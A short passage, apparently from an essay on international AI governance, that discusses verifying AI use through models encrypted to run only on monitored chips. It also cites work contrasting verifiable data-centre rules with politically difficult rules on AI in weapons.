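The possible exception in the table is a model that its developer encrypts so that it runs only on monitored chips. Inspectors could then, in principle, see every use of it, including small ones. This would not work for models whose weights have already been published. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small AI system may often be good enough for a narrow military task.

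Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that rules on AI inside weapons face severe political obstacles.
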